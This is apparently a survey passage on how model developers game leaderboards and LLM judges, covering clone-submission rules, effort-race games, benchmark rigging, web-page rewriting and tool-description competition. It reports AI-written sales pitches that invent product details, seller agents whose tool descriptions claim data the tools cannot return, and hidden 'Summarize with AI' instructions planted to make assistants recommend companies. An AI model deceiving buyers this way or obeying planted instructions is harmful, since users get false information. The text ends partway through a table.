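### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a ranking rule that removes nearly all the benefit of submitting clones, without requiring the operator to detect them. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models, and the operator fits Bradley–Terry scores as usual. The operator then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it.

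For example, suppose a developer ranks its three models A, B and C, in that order:

| Model | Score from votes | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,210 | 1,210 |
| B | 1,235 | 1,210 |
| C | 1,190 | 1,190 |

The votes put B above A, which contradicts the developer's ranking, so both receive the lower of their two scores. C keeps its score because it is already below the others. A rival with 1,220 points would have ranked below B under the standard rule, but it now ranks above all three.

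If A and B are clones, the standard rule gives the developer the better of two draws. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, the developer must rank them before knowing which will score higher by chance. If it ranks A first, its best corrected score is always A's own score, however well B does, so it gains nothing by submitting B.

In the simulations, even five clones produced almost no gain, although a few models still rose up to two places because of the new-competitor effect. The corrected rankings were also closer to the true order than the standard ones, even when developers made moderate errors in ranking their own models.

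But the rule can penalize an honest developer. If A had an unlucky score of 1,180, B and C would also fall to 1,180. Suppose A is a closed model with no chance of leading any ranking, while B could win the open-weight ranking. The developer may then put B first to protect it, even though A is better. One variant applies the correction separately within each ranking, which removes this incentive but can put the same two models in different orders in different rankings. Another variant ignores the developer's order when the confidence intervals don't overlap, so that a wrong order can't override clear evidence from votes.

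The guarantee is approximate. If each pair of models receives s votes, a developer can gain at most an amount of order 1/√s by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once, so quadrupling the votes halves the bound. The supporting proof also contains a term of order 1/√m, where m is the number of ranked models, so the guarantee requires many models as well as many votes.

The result also assumes that votes are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that every pair of models receives the same number of votes, that differences in model quality stay within a fixed limit, and that each developer has a limited number of distinct models. All models must enter before voting starts. On a live leaderboard, a developer could enter one clone, see its score, then enter another and rank it above the first, repeating this until a clone scores well by chance. Hays and colleagues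 leave this problem open.

You-Rank-We-Rank, like fresh votes, removes only the advantage that comes from luck. In the formal model, quality means whatever makes voters choose a model, so a developer that knows its emoji-filled variant will please voters can truthfully rank it first and keep the full benefit.

### When the evaluator is a language model

In July 2026, Arena launched AutoEvals, which ranks models without new human votes by using reward models trained on millions of its users' preferences, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. Automated judgments are cheap, so an operator can collect many more of them. With a hundred times as many independent comparisons, the standard error in the best-of-27 example would fall from 10 points to 1, and the expected gain from luck would fall from 20 points to 2.

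Submitting exact clones may gain a developer nothing. If the models and the judge always give the same output for the same input, two copies tested on the same prompts get identical scores, so the second copy adds no chance of a higher score. If the judge also scores answers one at a time, adding a clone doesn't change any other entry's score, so the developer gains nothing that way either.

Near-copies can still score too high by chance, and repeated judging removes only part of this error. Suppose a test has 400 prompts scored from 0 to 100. On each prompt, the judge makes one error that recurs whenever it scores the same answer, with a standard deviation of 40 points, and another that changes from run to run, with a standard deviation of 30. Averaged over 400 prompts, the standard deviations shrink to 2.0 and 1.5 points, or 2.5 combined. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants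 will then score about 5 points too high, and 3.2 of those points come from recurring errors.

Rescoring the same answers a thousand times would remove only the other 1.8 points. A new set of prompts would remove all 5 on average if the recurring errors are unrelated across prompts, but not a preference that applies to every prompt, such as one for long answers. The 1/√s guarantee also requires independent votes, and a thousand repeated verdicts on the same answers don't count as a thousand independent votes.

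Cheap judging also helps developers. To learn what Arena's voters like, a company has to enter its variants on Arena, where the operator can count them. If the judge is a model that anyone can download or rent, a developer can compare 1,000 variants on its own computers and enter only the winner. Suppose quality q and bias b each vary among the variants with a standard deviation of 10 points, and noise is negligible. The highest-scoring of 27 variants then gains about 14 points in both quality and bias, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 gains about 23 in each. The operator sees only one entry, so a cap on variants, a rule that every score be published, and You-Rank-We-Rank would all leave that entry's score unchanged.

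## Why competing developers keep spending effort on the score

Comparing 1,000 variants against a copy of the judge costs money, and so does training a model to please it. A developer will pay only if a better rank is worth more than it costs, and the cost of a better rank depends on what rivals spend. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyze this as a game. Each developer has a model with a fixed latent ability θ, which the operator can't observe. The developer chooses an amount e of benchmark-specific effort, meaning training that raises the score on one evaluation without a matching gain in general ability. The model then scores v(θ, e), the operator ranks the models by score, and each developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of its effort:

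payoff = R(rank) − c(e).

Here θ plays the part of true quality q, and effort buys bias b.

### Two developers and one first place

Suppose Developer A's model scores 70 without special training and Developer B's scores 68. Each extra point costs 1, first place earns 10 and second place earns nothing. The operator reports scores to one decimal place, and A wins ties. In the table, each row after the first shows one developer's best response to the row above it.

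| Choice | A's score | B's score | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody spends | 70.0 | 68.0 | 10 | 0 |
| B overtakes | 70.0 | 70.1 | 0 | 7.9 |
| A ties | 70.1 | 70.1 | 9.9 | −2.1 |
| B overtakes again | 70.1 | 70.2 | −0.1 | 7.8 |
| (many rounds later) A ties | 77.9 | 77.9 | 2.1 | −9.9 |
| B gives up, since winning would cost 10 | 77.9 | 68.0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| A stops spending | 70.0 | 68.0 | 10 | 0 |

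The last row is the same as the first. Whatever the two developers spend, at least one of them could do better by changing its amount. The game therefore has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, which is a set of fixed choices that no player wants to change alone.

The developers in this game choose once and at the same time, so the rows show steps in a line of reasoning rather than successive moves. On a live leaderboard, developers could end up spending more, because past spending can't be recovered. With both models at 77.9, B could win 10 by spending another 0.1, no matter how much it had already lost.

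Chen and colleagues consider only fixed choices. If the developers can randomize and scores are exact, the example does have an equilibrium. Each developer spends nothing 20% of the time and otherwise picks a target score at random between 70 and 78. Every target in that range gives A an average payoff of 2 and B an average payoff of 0, and neither can do better by changing strategy. B has the weaker model but comes first 48% of the time. On average, A spends 3.2 and B spends 4.8, for a total of 8, while first place is worth 10.

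### When the race can settle

The theorems rest on a few assumptions. Each additional unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before. The stronger model scores higher at equal effort. Effort never lowers a score, but its returns diminish and the score eventually levels off. The extra effort that a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, any pure-strategy equilibrium ranks the models by latent ability, apart from ties. Suppose a weaker model outranked a stronger one. The weaker model's developer must find the higher rank worth the extra effort of holding it. But the stronger model's developer could reach the same score with no more extra effort than that, so it would want to overtake, and this would not be an equilibrium.

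If ties never favor the weaker model, the only possible pure-strategy equilibrium is for no developer to spend any effort on the score. The developer in last place gains nothing from effort that leaves it last, so it spends none. The developer above it then stays ahead without effort, and the same reasoning applies up the ranking.

This equilibrium exists exactly when, for every model below first place, narrowly passing the next model up costs at least as much as the reward gained. If the condition fails for even one pair of neighboring models, no pure-strategy equilibrium exists. In the example, B must spend just over 2 to gain 10, so the condition fails. Nobody would spend if first place were worth 2 or less.

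The result about correct rankings doesn't cover games without a pure-strategy equilibrium, which is where the race is worst. In the example with random spending, the weaker model won almost half the time.

Chen and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium. This is an inference about typical rewards, because they did not measure what ranks are worth to developers. The conclusion is most plausible where scores are close, as on old benchmarks that every leading model nearly solves and new ones that every model fails.

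### Tuning every model before the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) suspected that some model families look better than others mainly because their developers trained more on the kind of task being tested. They proposed fine-tuning every model on the same task data before scoring it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this to 61 models and 24 benchmarks and found that rankings from different benchmarks agreed more closely afterward.

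Chen and colleagues study how this method, which they call tune-before-test, changes incentives. The operator announces that it will give every model the same amount of tuning, and developers then decide how much effort to add. Because returns diminish, the operator's tuning uses up the easy gains for everyone.

A scaling law from the paper shows how strong this effect can be. The log-odds of a model's score, rescaled to run from the model's floor to its ceiling, equal α + β log(1 + e), where α is the starting level, β is the rate of learning and e is the effort, measured here in training steps. If two models have the same β, floor and ceiling, the weaker one catches up when its 1 + e is a fixed multiple of the stronger one's. Suppose the weaker model needs 18 steps to match the untuned stronger model, which makes the multiple 19. After both models have trained for 3,000 steps, the weaker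 one needs 18 × 3,001 = 54,018 additional steps to match the stronger one's score at that point.

The case study used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and Winogrande, a test of whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Chen and colleagues used model size as a proxy for ability. They trained each model for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples each and fitted the scaling law to its accuracy. Without tuning, 18 extra steps for one model would change the ranking, but after every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps, it would take at least 384,668 extra steps. This is more than the 54,018 above because, in the fitted curves, larger models learn faster and level off at higher accuracy.

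The figure of 384,668 steps comes from extending the fitted curves to more than 100 times the longest training run, so its exact size means little, though the steep rise in effort is credible. The choice of models also favored the assumption about effort gaps, because they share a maker and much of their training but differ greatly in size. Two rival developers may have models of nearly equal ability that learn at different rates, and if the weaker model learns faster, the assumption fails.

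The amount of tuning an operator needs is similarly uncertain. For a reward worth 1,000 steps of effort, Chen and colleagues estimate that about four steps of tuning would remove the incentive to overtake, assuming the stronger model learns three times as fast as the weaker one. If both models learn at the same rate and start 18 steps apart, the operator would need about 55 steps. Both amounts are small, but for a reward worth a million steps, equal learning rates would require about 55,000 steps of tuning for every model.

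### Closed models behind an interface

Tune-before-test requires access to the model's parameters, so an operator that can only query a closed model can't tune it. The operator could ask the developer to do the tuning, but couldn't check that the developer stopped at the agreed amount. It could also put the same worked examples in every model's prompt. That would equalize knowledge of the format, but nobody has shown that it makes further training not worth the effort.

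In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) remove a different obstacle, the need for suitable training data. Their method first trains a model on one labeled question. It then trains the model on the benchmark's unlabeled questions, rewarding the answer the model gives most often. On a set of math problems, changing the labeled question shifted accuracy by less than 1%. With ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, changing the source of the examples shifted the same model's accuracy by over 16%, enough to reorder many leaderboards.

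They also found that preparation can account for much of a score. Specialized versions of one 7-billion-parameter math model had reported scores averaging about 27% above the original's, but the gap nearly vanished once all the models had received the same preparation. Versions trained on the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage. Giving models the same preparation changes their parameters, so the method doesn't help with closed models. It also needs answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't work for cover letters.

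Even if every developer had the access needed to prepare equally, preparing for an LLM judge could mean training every model toward whatever the judge rewards, including its biases, whereas preparing for a test with an answer key teaches every model the task. Developers might then be on an equal footing, but the operator would be comparing models that have all learned to exploit the judge.

Returns to effort against a judge may not diminish steadily either. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments with planted biases, exploitation could take hundreds of training steps to begin. A developer that stopped tuning before then could leave a large gain to any competitor that trained a little longer.

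Finally, a router sends users to the model its developer released, not the copy the operator tuned. Zhang and colleagues say direct evaluation remains useful for measuring performance at deployment. Tune-before-test estimates what a model could do after tuning, which is more useful to a customer who plans to fine-tune an open model than to one who wants a question answered now.

### Which developers turn to gaming

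In the game by Chen and colleagues, ability is fixed, so developers can improve only their scores. In *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) let contestants choose between two kinds of effort. Creative effort produces improvements that carry over to other problems, and it is more productive for abler contestants. Their example is the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest by a margin of over 10%. Mechanistic effort, such as an automatic search over settings, raises only the contest score and works equally well for everyone.

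Contestants know their own ability but not their rivals', and the final score depends partly on chance. Each contestant receives a prize for its rank and a private benefit from the score itself, such as a better reputation, but total effort reduces its net benefit. Qiu and colleagues compare each contestant's effort in the contest with its effort without prizes. A contestant engages in benchmark hacking if the contest increases its mechanistic effort but not its creative effort.

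They prove that the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium in which more able contestants build models that score at least as well on average. Noise in the scores makes this equilibrium possible, because a tiny amount of extra effort makes a win only slightly more likely, so nobody can secure first place by narrowly overtaking a rival. The least able contestants engage in benchmark hacking. Creative effort isn't worthwhile for them, so they respond to prizes with more mechanistic effort, while more able contestants increase their creative effort.

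Strong developers may also exploit the judge's biases. Contestants of middling ability increase both creative and mechanistic effort, which the definition doesn't count as hacking. A revised version of the paper adds AI tools that make mechanistic effort easier. In that version, steep enough prizes can lead even the ablest contestants, who would otherwise do only creative work, to add some mechanistic effort. An operator may therefore see b rise across the whole field, although q rises with it only among the abler developers.

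Qiu and colleagues report that data from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests, support the model. To measure effort, they classified the techniques in about 1,500 public scripts from 28 contests. Only about 3% of entries had public code, and contestants who share their code may differ from those who don't.

### Weighting the parts of a test

An operator also influences effort by deciding how much each part of a test counts. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, study a single lab that wants a high total score but dislikes risk. For a single test item, they find that the best weight is

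v = xw / (x + rs),

where w is the social value of better performance on the item, x is how strongly performance responds to the lab's effort, s is the variance of the result and r is the lab's aversion to risk. If w = 1, x = 1 and rs = 0.25, the item should have a weight of 0.8. If the noise is four times as large, the weight falls to 0.5. A lab that may get no credit for its work needs a larger expected gain before it will invest, so effort on noisy items is more expensive to encourage.

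Haupt and colleagues used these three quantities to audit common benchmarks. They took values from a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to help with or take over, and none of the math benchmarks did well by that standard. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective way to improve about half the items, while reinforcement learning was most effective for a third and additional pretraining for only 14%. Equal weights, the usual choice, would therefore steer labs toward whatever fine-tuning can improve. They do not claim that workers' preferences capture all of social welfare, and their estimates of improvability and noise come from small models.

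An operator could apply the formula to the criteria in a judge's rubric, but the formula gives more weight to criteria that respond readily to effort. In the model, every gain is real. If a criterion responds readily because developers can easily fake it, the formula would increase the reward for faking it, so an operator would have to estimate x from a reference score rather than the judge's own. The model also has only one lab, so it leaves out labs' efforts to overtake rivals.

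### How many tasks it takes to reach first place

Developers can also game a multi-task benchmark by training on just a few of its tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) treats this as election fraud. Each task is a voter that ranks the models, and training on a task's test data is a bribe that moves the developer's model to the top of that voter's ranking without reordering the others.

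Finding the cheapest set of tasks to bribe is NP-hard when the leaderboard uses mean win rate (the share of models that a model matches or beats on a task, averaged over tasks), so no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because standard software solved the problem exactly for the real leaderboards in the study.

Gordienko and colleagues computed how many tasks each model would need to reach first place on two benchmarks. They used 22 models and 57 subjects for MMLU, and 4,507 models and 24 tasks for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The table gives the figure for the median model.

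| How the leaderboard combines tasks | MMLU subjects needed, of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Averages are easy to game because a huge gain on one task can make up for small deficits on many others. A model that trails the leader by an average of 5 points over 57 subjects is 285 points behind in total, so gains of 50 points on each of six subjects would close the gap. Under mean win rate, once a model ranks first on a task, extra points on that task don't improve its score.

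The figures are calculated as if training on a task brought a perfect score, did no harm elsewhere and drew no response from rivals. Real developers would usually need to train on more tasks. However, models near the top need fewer than the median model, and when MMLU is ranked by average score, about 14% of models could take first place by training on five subjects or fewer. A drawback of mean win rate is that it depends on which other models take part, so entering clones can change it. Stanford's HELM leaderboard once used mean win rate, but a 2025 edition used average scores instead, partly because of this dependence.

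With a shared LLM judge, a developer may not have to raise a model's score one task at a time. If the same judge scores all 57 subjects and overrates long answers in every one, the developer can move the model up in all of them by making its answers longer. Requiring success on many tasks protects the ranking only to the extent that the judge's flaws differ between tasks.

### Winner-take-all or proportional shares

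An operator that runs its own router decides how traffic depends on the score. Suppose five developers compete for traffic worth 10, and passing the next model up always costs 2. The condition from *Leaderboard Incentives* then depends on the largest difference in reward between neighboring ranks:

| Division of the traffic | Rewards for ranks 1 to 5 | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 |
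| Top two share equally | 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |
| Even steps | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 |

A winner-take-all reward gives the second-placed developer a reason to spend effort on the score, and an equal split between the top two gives the third-placed developer a reason. When the reward changes in even steps between ranks, nobody gains from overtaking.

The operator can also base traffic shares directly on scores, so that a narrow lead brings only slightly more traffic. Suppose A and B from the first example score 70 and 68, and A's share is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/5)), where d is A's lead in points. A then receives 60% of the traffic and B 40%. An extra point changes a developer's share by at most 5 percentage points. That gain is worth at most 0.5, but the point costs 1, so neither developer spends anything.

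In this example, the softer rule serves users better on average than winner-take-all. It sends 40% of queries to the weaker model. Under winner-take-all, the equilibrium with random spending sends all the traffic to the weaker model 48% of the time, and the developers spend 8 competing.

The advantage depends on what traffic is worth. If all the traffic were worth 50 instead of 10, then at the starting scores an extra point would bring in about 2.4, and both developers would start spending again. To prevent this, the operator would have to make shares respond even less to scores.

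Rewards are also gradual in Raman and colleagues' model, because each developer maximizes an average of its chances of beating each rival. They prove that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists if returns to investment diminish fast enough. For example, with a single capability and Bradley–Terry win probabilities, the condition holds if capability grows as a·log(1 + investment) and a is at most 1.

Gradual rewards also weaken the incentive for honest work. Under the 60–40 split, B would not spend 1 to raise its true quality by a point. This is why Qiu and colleagues reach the seemingly opposite conclusion and recommend steeper prizes, which in their model lead to more creative effort and fewer contestants who hack. Chen and colleagues leave out honest improvement, so steeper rewards can only cause waste in their game.

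The recommendation from Qiu and colleagues also applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because they call one set of prizes steeper than another only if every difference between neighboring ranks is at least as large. Moving from shares of 60% and 40% to 100% and 0% meets this definition, but moving from 50%, 30% and 20% to 100%, 0% and 0% does not, because the difference between second and third place shrinks from 10 points to zero. With three or more developers, their theorem therefore usually doesn't apply to the choice between proportional shares and winner-take-all.

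Which approach is better depends on how easily developers can raise b compared with q. If a reference score shows that most recent gains were real, an operator can reasonably reward small leads more strongly. If the judge's scores are rising faster than the reference, shares that change gradually with score limit what developers gain from exploiting the judge. Treating close scores as ties is a simple compromise, but it gives the developer of the best model outside the tied group a strong incentive to get into it.

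The operator of a public leaderboard has less control because customers and journalists decide how much first place is worth. The operator can choose how to combine tasks and can tune open models before testing them, but it can't stop readers from choosing the top-ranked model.

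## What is seen where many parties already compete for a shared evaluator

Formal models show what developers could gain by chasing a score, but not how far real competitors go or what happens to users when they do. Evidence on both comes from settings that share some features of a marketplace in which many developers train models against one LLM judge:

| Setting | Evaluator | What competitors change | Do rivals adapt to one another? | Check on true quality |
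|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers on Arena | Human voters | The model | Yes | None |
| Models trained to win over an audience | A language model | The model | No | A detector of false and harmful claims |
| Edited tool descriptions | Language models | A short text | No, but edits compete | None needed, as the tools are identical |
| Web pages rewritten for answer engines | Language models | The page's text | Only in simulation | Faithfulness to the original page, in one study |
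| Tools sold by AI agents | Language models | A short text | Yes | Recorded results of running each tool |

### Developers on Arena

In Raman and colleagues' theory, a shared leaderboard can make models alike because every developer faces the same weights on capabilities. In one numerical example, two developers have very different production methods, and each spends all its money on a different input. Their models still end up with almost the same profile of strengths, because one capability carries 65% of the weight and both developers aim for it.

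Developers can also stay distinct if they have different strengths. Suppose coding and writing count equally. Developer A's coding skill is log(1 + x) when it invests x in coding, but the same investment in writing brings only a quarter as much skill. Developer B has the opposite strengths. Each unit of investment costs 1/18, measured in the same units as the win rate. If A invests one unit in coding and B invests one unit in writing, A wins two-thirds of the coding comparisons and a third of the writing ones. A little more investment in coding would raise A's overall win rate by 1/18 per unit, which equals the cost, while a little investment in writing would raise it by only 1/36 per unit. The same is true for B with coding and writing swapped, so neither developer has a reason to change its investment.

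The data cover 422 models from 59 organizations on Arena between March 2024 and September 2026. For 12 developers with enough releases, Raman and colleagues compared each developer's deficit in a category with its improvement in that category at the next release. An additional 10 points of deficit was associated with 4.8 more points of improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers, and measurement noise alone did not appear to explain it.

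To compare profiles, the researchers subtracted each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty from the ratings. The remaining differences had the same sign in every quarter for 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category. Cohere, for example, was better at creative writing in every quarter than its overall strength would suggest. The average size of these differences grew and then shrank.

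Overall performance converged more clearly. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gaps to the 20th and 50th fell by 61% and 66%. Usage also spread out on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. The researchers measured this with the effective number of models, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared usage shares. Four models with equal shares count as 4, but if one has 70% and the others have 10% each, they count as 1.9. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of models rose 2.4-fold, and the same measure for developers rose 2.7-fold.

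These results are correlational, and Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused the convergence. Developers also share research, hire one another's staff and buy similar hardware, so their models might have converged anyway. The 4.8 points could come from real gains or from a better fit to the voters' tastes, and the ratings can't separate the two.

OpenRouter usage is a sign of quality that is partly independent of Arena ratings, since people usually stop using a model that serves them badly. But customers may choose models by their Arena rank, and some of the traffic comes from automatic routers. The spread of usage across models is good evidence that no single winner has taken the whole market, but weaker evidence that quality rose as fast as the ratings.

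### Models trained to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against an audience simulated by GPT-4o-mini, and checked how else the training changed them. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people, each with a short biography. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each simulated person read two messages, wrote down a reaction and picked one. The audience never saw the source texts, so it could not check the messages' claims against them.

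The researchers used two training methods. One fine-tuned the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught the model to predict the audience's written reactions. The trained models competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o compared each message with its source and flagged false or harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. Its false claims include misrepresentation of products and disinformation.

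| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material, but after training the pitch praised its soft silicone, which was not in the product description. An invented detail can make a pitch more convincing, and this audience had no way to penalize it.

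The increases are smaller than the paper's headline figures suggest. The best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's social media posts. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to 13. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different runs. The sales figure is from Llama trained only on preferred messages, and the deception figure is from Llama trained with text feedback. Sales rose by almost the same amount in both runs, but deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7% in the first.

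The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. They repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The models' win rates stayed about the same or rose, and misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased. But disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

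The gains carried over to people. When El and Zou showed participants pairs of pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models, they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to its win rate with the simulated audience. The test did not measure whether participants would notice a false claim, and El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication.

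The simulated audience is less of a drawback for studying LLM judges, because the judge is a language model too. El and Zou make the same point about future markets where AI agents do the shopping. The lack of real rivals is a more serious limitation. During training, a model's messages competed only with other messages from the same model, and it was then tested against its untrained version. The experiment shows what pressure to win can do to one developer's model, but not what happens after competitors respond.

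### Tools that compete through their descriptions

AI agents often call outside programs, known as tools, to search a database or check the weather. Many tools do the same job, and an agent usually has to choose among them by reading short texts their developers wrote.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two identical tools and edited the description of one. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the tool listed first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders. They added one sentence that called the tool the most effective for its purpose and urged the model to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool 7.5 times as often as the original, and Qwen2.5-7B used it 7.8 times as often. When the researchers combined this sentence with a longer description,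 a usage example and claims of popularity, the ratios rose to 12.2 and 11.2.

The added sentence also swayed OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before answering. The model correctly used the tool with that sentence in 87.2% of cases and the unedited tool in none.

The researchers also had edited descriptions compete with one another. These are averages over ten models:

| Tool 1 | Tool 2 | Correct use of tool 1 | Correct use of tool 2 |
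|---|---|---|---|
| Added sentence | Original | 81.8% | 7.3% |
| Combined edits | Original | 56.3% | 18.3% |
| Added sentence | Combined edits | 36.8% | 38.3% |

An edit that brings eleven times the usage against an unedited rival brings almost no advantage against a well-edited one. But a developer who stopped editing would lose to edited rivals, as in the first two rows, so each developer has to keep editing even when it no longer brings a gain.

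*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports a similar advantage with real products. It took ten groups of five tool servers that do equivalent jobs, and in each group improved one server's description and left the other four unchanged. For requests with little detail, models chose the improved server 78% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. Some of this advantage may be legitimate, because the new description explained more clearly what the server did.

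In both experiments, the competing tools did the same job, so users lost little when the model chose between them based on wording. How much harm this causes depends on what happens when the tools differ.

### Web pages written for answer engines

Publishers have a similar incentive when systems such as ChatGPT search the web and write an answer from the pages they find. Generative engine optimization, or GEO, means rewriting a page so that these systems cite it more often or more prominently. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an active industry in which companies such as Profound and AirOps query live engines repeatedly, track which pages the engines cite, and use the results to write new material, often for outside sites as well as the client's own.

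Sellers of these services often claim that GEO can raise visibility by up to 40%. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Martinez (2026) traces the number to the 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues that named the practice. They gave GPT-3.5 five pages and measured each page's share of the answer, weighting text near the beginning more heavily. Adding quotations to one page raised its share from 19.3% to 27.2%. Because the model was given the page, the experiment didn't measure whether a search would have found it or whether anyone would have clicked on it.

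The shares add up to 100%, so a page can gain share only if others lose it. A method that added citations more than doubled the share of the page ranked fifth in the search results, but the first-ranked page lost 30% of its share when its publisher used the same method.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on about 1,900 queries, covering products, games, books, news and other material, and measured how many places a page moved up in the order of citations. Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant improvement. The most successful method, which put a summary written for language models at the top of the page, moved retail products up by 0.36 places on average when GPT-4o-mini wrote the answer. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same method moved them down by 0.32. Placing a document first in the model's input moved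 it up by 2.77 places with GPT-4o-mini.

A publisher has to do well on several engines at once, and the reversal between these two models shows that a trick that works on one can fail on another. A developer who faces one shared judge can specialize in what that judge scores highly.

Puerto and colleagues then applied the same method to between one and all ten of the competing documents. The average gain among those documents shrank steadily as their number rose, and approached zero when the method was applied to all ten. Part of this decline is arithmetic, since ten documents can't all move up the same list. The advantage is therefore temporary, but a measure based on ranks can't show whether the answers became better or worse for users.

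*Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how a page's share of a model's answer changes when competing pages are rewritten. The study gave a model five pages per query and rewrote up to four of a page's competitors, using a mixture of known methods. An untouched page started with 20.0% of the answer, but its share averaged 18.0% across adoption levels from none to 80%. Rewriting still helped, as a page with added statistics averaged 21.7% over the same levels. But when all four competitors had been rewritten, every page that used a single method had a smaller share than an untouched page had when no pages were rewritten. A publisher therefore has a reason to rewrite its page regardless of what others do, even though it ends up worse off than if nobody had.

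The researchers also trained a small model to read the rival pages and choose a combination of 15 rewriting methods, which worked much better. Pages rewritten this way took 32.6% of the answer without competition and lost only about a ninth of that share as adoption rose to 80%. But they also strayed further from their sources. A language model rated the faithfulness of the resulting answers at 4.9, compared with 8.3 when nobody had rewritten the page. Sourirajan and colleagues say that this rating counts true additions as departures from the source, and that their instructions forbade invented quotations and numbers. The rating doesn't show how much of the added text was accurate. The simulated competitors also used fixed methods and never responded to the new one, so its lead might shrink if others copied it.

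Evidence from live systems is much weaker. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a benchmark that includes the search step most experiments leave out. In that benchmark, rewriting only the body of a page reduced its citations by 6% because the new text made the page harder to find. In a study of one website that had optimized some of its pages, total visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold, but visits to the untouched pages also grew 3.5-fold because ChatGPT was growing. After a correction for this growth, the optimization appeared to multiply visits by 1.8, but a check on the method did not settle whether this effect was real.

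Some parties have nonetheless gone beyond honest rewriting. Wen and colleagues cite a Microsoft report on "Summarize with AI" links that contain hidden instructions designed to make assistants recommend particular companies. They also cite a 2026 incident in China, recorded by the OECD, in which planted material allegedly led chatbots to recommend fictitious or poor products.

### A market in which every seller adapts

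In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let many sellers respond to one another and measured whether buyers got what they needed. They built two markets from real software tools, one for Amazon data and one for Instagram data. Each market had ten tools and 360 questions, such as what a certain product's bestseller rank was. Before the markets opened, the researchers ran every tool on every product or account to learn which questions it could answer. On Amazon, the two best tools could answer 92% and 83% of the questions, and four tools could answer none.

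An AI agent represented each seller. In every round, it saw its tool's original description, one real example of the tool's output, all the current descriptions and the number of times buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction was to get its tool selected more often in the next round, with no mention of exaggeration or honesty. It could rewrite the description or leave it alone. The buyers were also AI agents (Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol). They received one question at a time and chose a tool using only the descriptions, which appeared in random order.

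Tang and colleagues ran the market with five different models as sellers. With all five, the tool descriptions listed more and more types of data over time, including some that the tool failed to return for most products or accounts. The researchers call this growth in claims toolflation. In seven of the ten combinations of seller model and market, the most capable tool's share of choices fell by at least 10 percentage points.

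The effect on buyers depended on which model the sellers ran on. With four of the five models, sellers mostly added types of data that appeared in their example output, and buyers moved to other capable tools and answered about as many questions as before. Sellers that ran on the fifth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, claimed types of data that their own example contradicted. Their final descriptions contained an average of 4.7 such claims on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, out of 12 possible types of data. With the other models, the average was never above 0.8. The Gemini sellers also copied the wording of the most popular tools until all the descriptions looked nearly the same.

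| Buyers' success | Amazon | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
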